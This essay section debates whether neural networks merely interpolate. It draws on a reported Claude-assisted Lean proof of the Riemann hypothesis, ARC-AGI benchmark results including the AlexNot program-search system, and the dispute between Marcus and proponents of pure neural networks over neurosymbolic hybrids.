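### Can a network that only interpolates do this?

Nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so Claude's training data can't have contained one. The system also couldn't have found one by feeding Lean random steps, because even with only two choices per step, a 1,000-step proof would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, candidates. Something had to recognize promising steps on a problem without a known solution. Alpöge's judgement provided part of that guidance, but he didn't write the 17 million lines himself.

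The model may have interpolated between known techniques, but mathematicians also build new proofs largely from old techniques. If interpolation includes proving the Riemann hypothesis, we can't infer what networks are unable to do from the claim that they can only interpolate.

A network that has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof on each attempt has a 99% chance of writing at least one in 500 independent attempts, and Lean can identify it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. Retraction Watch put the number with solutions or progress at 372, or about 9%. That rate is remarkable for hard research problems, but it means that a fitted function can be very useful far from its data without being reliable there, provided that something else catches the failures.

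### What a correct proof leaves out

A proof gives the steps from the assumptions to the conclusion but omits the dead ends and the reasons for trying one step before another. In the triangle problem, the line "let D be the midpoint of BC" would be the same whether the network had learned a general principle about symmetrical figures or had merely been trained on thousands of similar problems where midpoints helped. Lean's checkers process only the finished proof, so they can't distinguish these cases either.

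Asking a model how it produced a proof wouldn't establish what method it used. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it had added two numbers didn't match the method it had used. Later Claude models may explain their mathematics more accurately, but researchers would have to check those explanations by intervening on the network while it worked on a proof.

The ideas in a proof can be hard to extract even when every step is explicit. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a guide to the Riemann proof that he was writing with help from several language models. On 22 November the guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove, though the Lean version had already passed his checks. A computer could check the proof well before any person could explain it, even though symbolic systems have a reputation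 for transparency.

### Puzzles with new rules

Nobody can be sure how much a famous theorem resembles the mathematics in a model's training data. The AI researcher François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, in 2019 to reduce this problem. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with hand-written rules or enough training data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger explain his reasoning that even a program with no intelligence could solve anything by brute force with unlimited resources. Chollet therefore wanted to test how efficiently a system handles problems that are new to it.

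Each puzzle shows two to six pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. For example, the rule might be that the largest shape in every grid turns red, and the test grid might contain shapes that don't appear in the examples. No two puzzles have the same rule, so a programmer can't write the rules in advance, and a handful of examples is far too few for ordinary training. The rules involve only basic ideas such as movement, counting and sameness, so specialist knowledge helps little.

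ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, often combines several rules in one puzzle and leaves out puzzles that brute force can solve. Pure language models scored 0% at its launch, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2025). ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests, argued that bigger models wouldn't be enough and that models would need new ways to adapt during a test. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small games whose rules the player has to discover. The best models initially scored under 1%.

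Case and Danger's AlexNot contains no neural network. It writes many small programs for each puzzle, keeps and varies the ones that describe the examples most compactly, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to guide the search. This preference for compact descriptions is close to the minimum description length principle. AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles (13.33%), at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle.

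The scores below for the leading language models are from November 2026. Mowshowitz reported them in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, which quotes ARC Prize. NVARC is the neural system that won the 2025 ARC-AGI-2 contest.

| System | Test and setup | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | 100% |
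| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 70.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | 79% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC-AGI-2 | 95.8% |
| NVARC | ARC-AGI-2, private puzzles | 24.0% |
| AlexNot | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 13.33% |
| AlexNot and NVARC together | ARC-AGI-2, contest leaderboard | 31.53% |

Case and Danger describe AlexNot as on par with the top three entries in the 2025 contest. ARC Prize lists those entries at 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.6%, so AlexNot beat only the third. They were also scored on private puzzles, while AlexNot was scored on public ones, which anyone can study while writing a program. The cost comparison is better supported, since the contest entries cost about $0.20 per puzzle, over 5,000 times as much as AlexNot. AlexNot also seems to solve some puzzles that NVARC misses, although the two systems' combined score and NVARC's own score may not cover the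 same puzzles.

AlexNot shows that a search for short programs can find some new rules with very little compute and no training. It is still far behind Astra, and Case and Danger don't recommend going back to purely symbolic AI.

Astra's and Fable's scores are hard to reconcile with the view that a network contains only what training fitted. If a model's weights stay fixed while it solves a puzzle, the rule it discovers must be in its temporary internal state or in the text it writes. The weights can contain at most a general method for finding such rules, or a large stock of pieces to build them from. The stock of pieces is more plausible than it would have been in 2019, because developers can train on thousands of similar puzzles. Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores differ by almost 30 points because of the setup around the model, so neither measures the network alone.

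### Who was right?

Gary Marcus, who recommended hybrids in his 2022 exchange with Browning and LeCun, thinks such systems prove him right. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), he gives that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He writes that it is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling, and calls this a "massive vindication". He also counts AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof and any chatbot that runs code as neurosymbolic, on the grounds that running code hands part of the work to symbolic AI. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) makes the scholarly case that hybrids are the most promising way to combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning.

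Marcus applied the same argument to the Riemann proof. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), he credited Alpöge's guidance, Lean, and the more than two million lines of Mathlib that people had written over years. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, calling it an amazing use of brute force that might not carry over to much else. He based this partly on the proof's length, which he put at 250,000 pages. A version less than half a percent as long, at about 76,000 lines, appeared three days later and also passed Rubinstein's checks.

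The position Browning and LeCun took in 2022 suggests a different reading, in which Lean and Python are outside the network, much as they are outside a mathematician who uses them. The network learned to write both languages from examples, and its output determines when to call the tools, what to send them and how to respond to an error message. On this view, a network that writes valid Lean has learned to manipulate symbols without a built-in symbolic module, which Marcus had considered unlikely.

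One way to divide the credit between the network and the symbolic tool is to imagine removing each in turn, as researchers do with the units in a network. Without a network or a person, Lean can fill in small gaps, but it doesn't come up with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Networks can do much more without Lean than Lean can do alone. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language, and more than half of OpenAI's 2026 manuscripts had no Lean code. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, all experts on Lean, wrote in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026) that AI had become remarkably good at proving theorems "both formally and informally".

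This comparison covers only what a system uses while it runs. Lean may also have supplied much of the training signal. In his *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), Marcus complained that OpenAI hadn't disclosed its procedure, and said that its model could be a step towards general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data. He is right that we can't tell which from the manuscripts alone.

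Marcus's claim that symbolic tools are useful is better supported than his claim to have been proved right. The tools plainly help, and the certainty about the Riemann proof comes from Lean. But Marcus would also call a network a hybrid if it had learned to manipulate symbols by itself, and under a definition that broad, almost any successful system would have proved him right. The label also settles little about the chess network that played without search, because that network had learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a symbolic program.

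The two sides also disagree about how far the methods will spread, though both think success depends on being able to check the answers. Marcus expects the methods to help less in fields such as biology and business, where nobody can verify an answer the way Lean verifies a proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), expects them to work for anything that people can definitely test, including AI research itself.

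### Which kinds of hybrid help

A third position is that the benefit depends on where the symbols go. Lappin's *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI* (2025) compares systems that put symbolic structure inside a network with systems that keep a network and a symbolic program separate and pass information between them.

Adding grammatical trees to the language models BERT and RoBERTa usually raised accuracy by only 1–2%, and Lappin reports that such gains tend to shrink as the ordinary network gets more training data. These results fit "The Bitter Lesson" and give some support to Browning and LeCun's doubts about a built-in symbolic module, though adding grammar to a network is a much milder change than routing all its reasoning through symbols.

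Systems that keep the network and the symbolic program separate have done better. In one, a network labels the digits in pictures of sudoku grids, and a logic program learns from the labels what makes a grid valid. This system needed much less training data than networks alone and performed better when the researchers rotated the images. AlphaGeometry and the systems that use Lean have the same basic design. Lappin still calls the advantage a conjecture, because few studies have compared such hybrids with the best current networks. In *Symbols and Neurons* (2026), Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano reviewed 273 studies and found that researchers often report that hybrids learn from fewer examples, but evaluate the hybrids inconsistently.

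In Lappin's last example, two language models had to turn problems into equations for a standard optimization program to solve. The tasks included finding a short route through many cities and choosing what to pack in a knapsack with a weight limit. GPT-4o did much better with the program than without it, but Llama 3.1 70B did poorly even with it. The program could solve the equations it was given, but it relied on the model to write the right ones.
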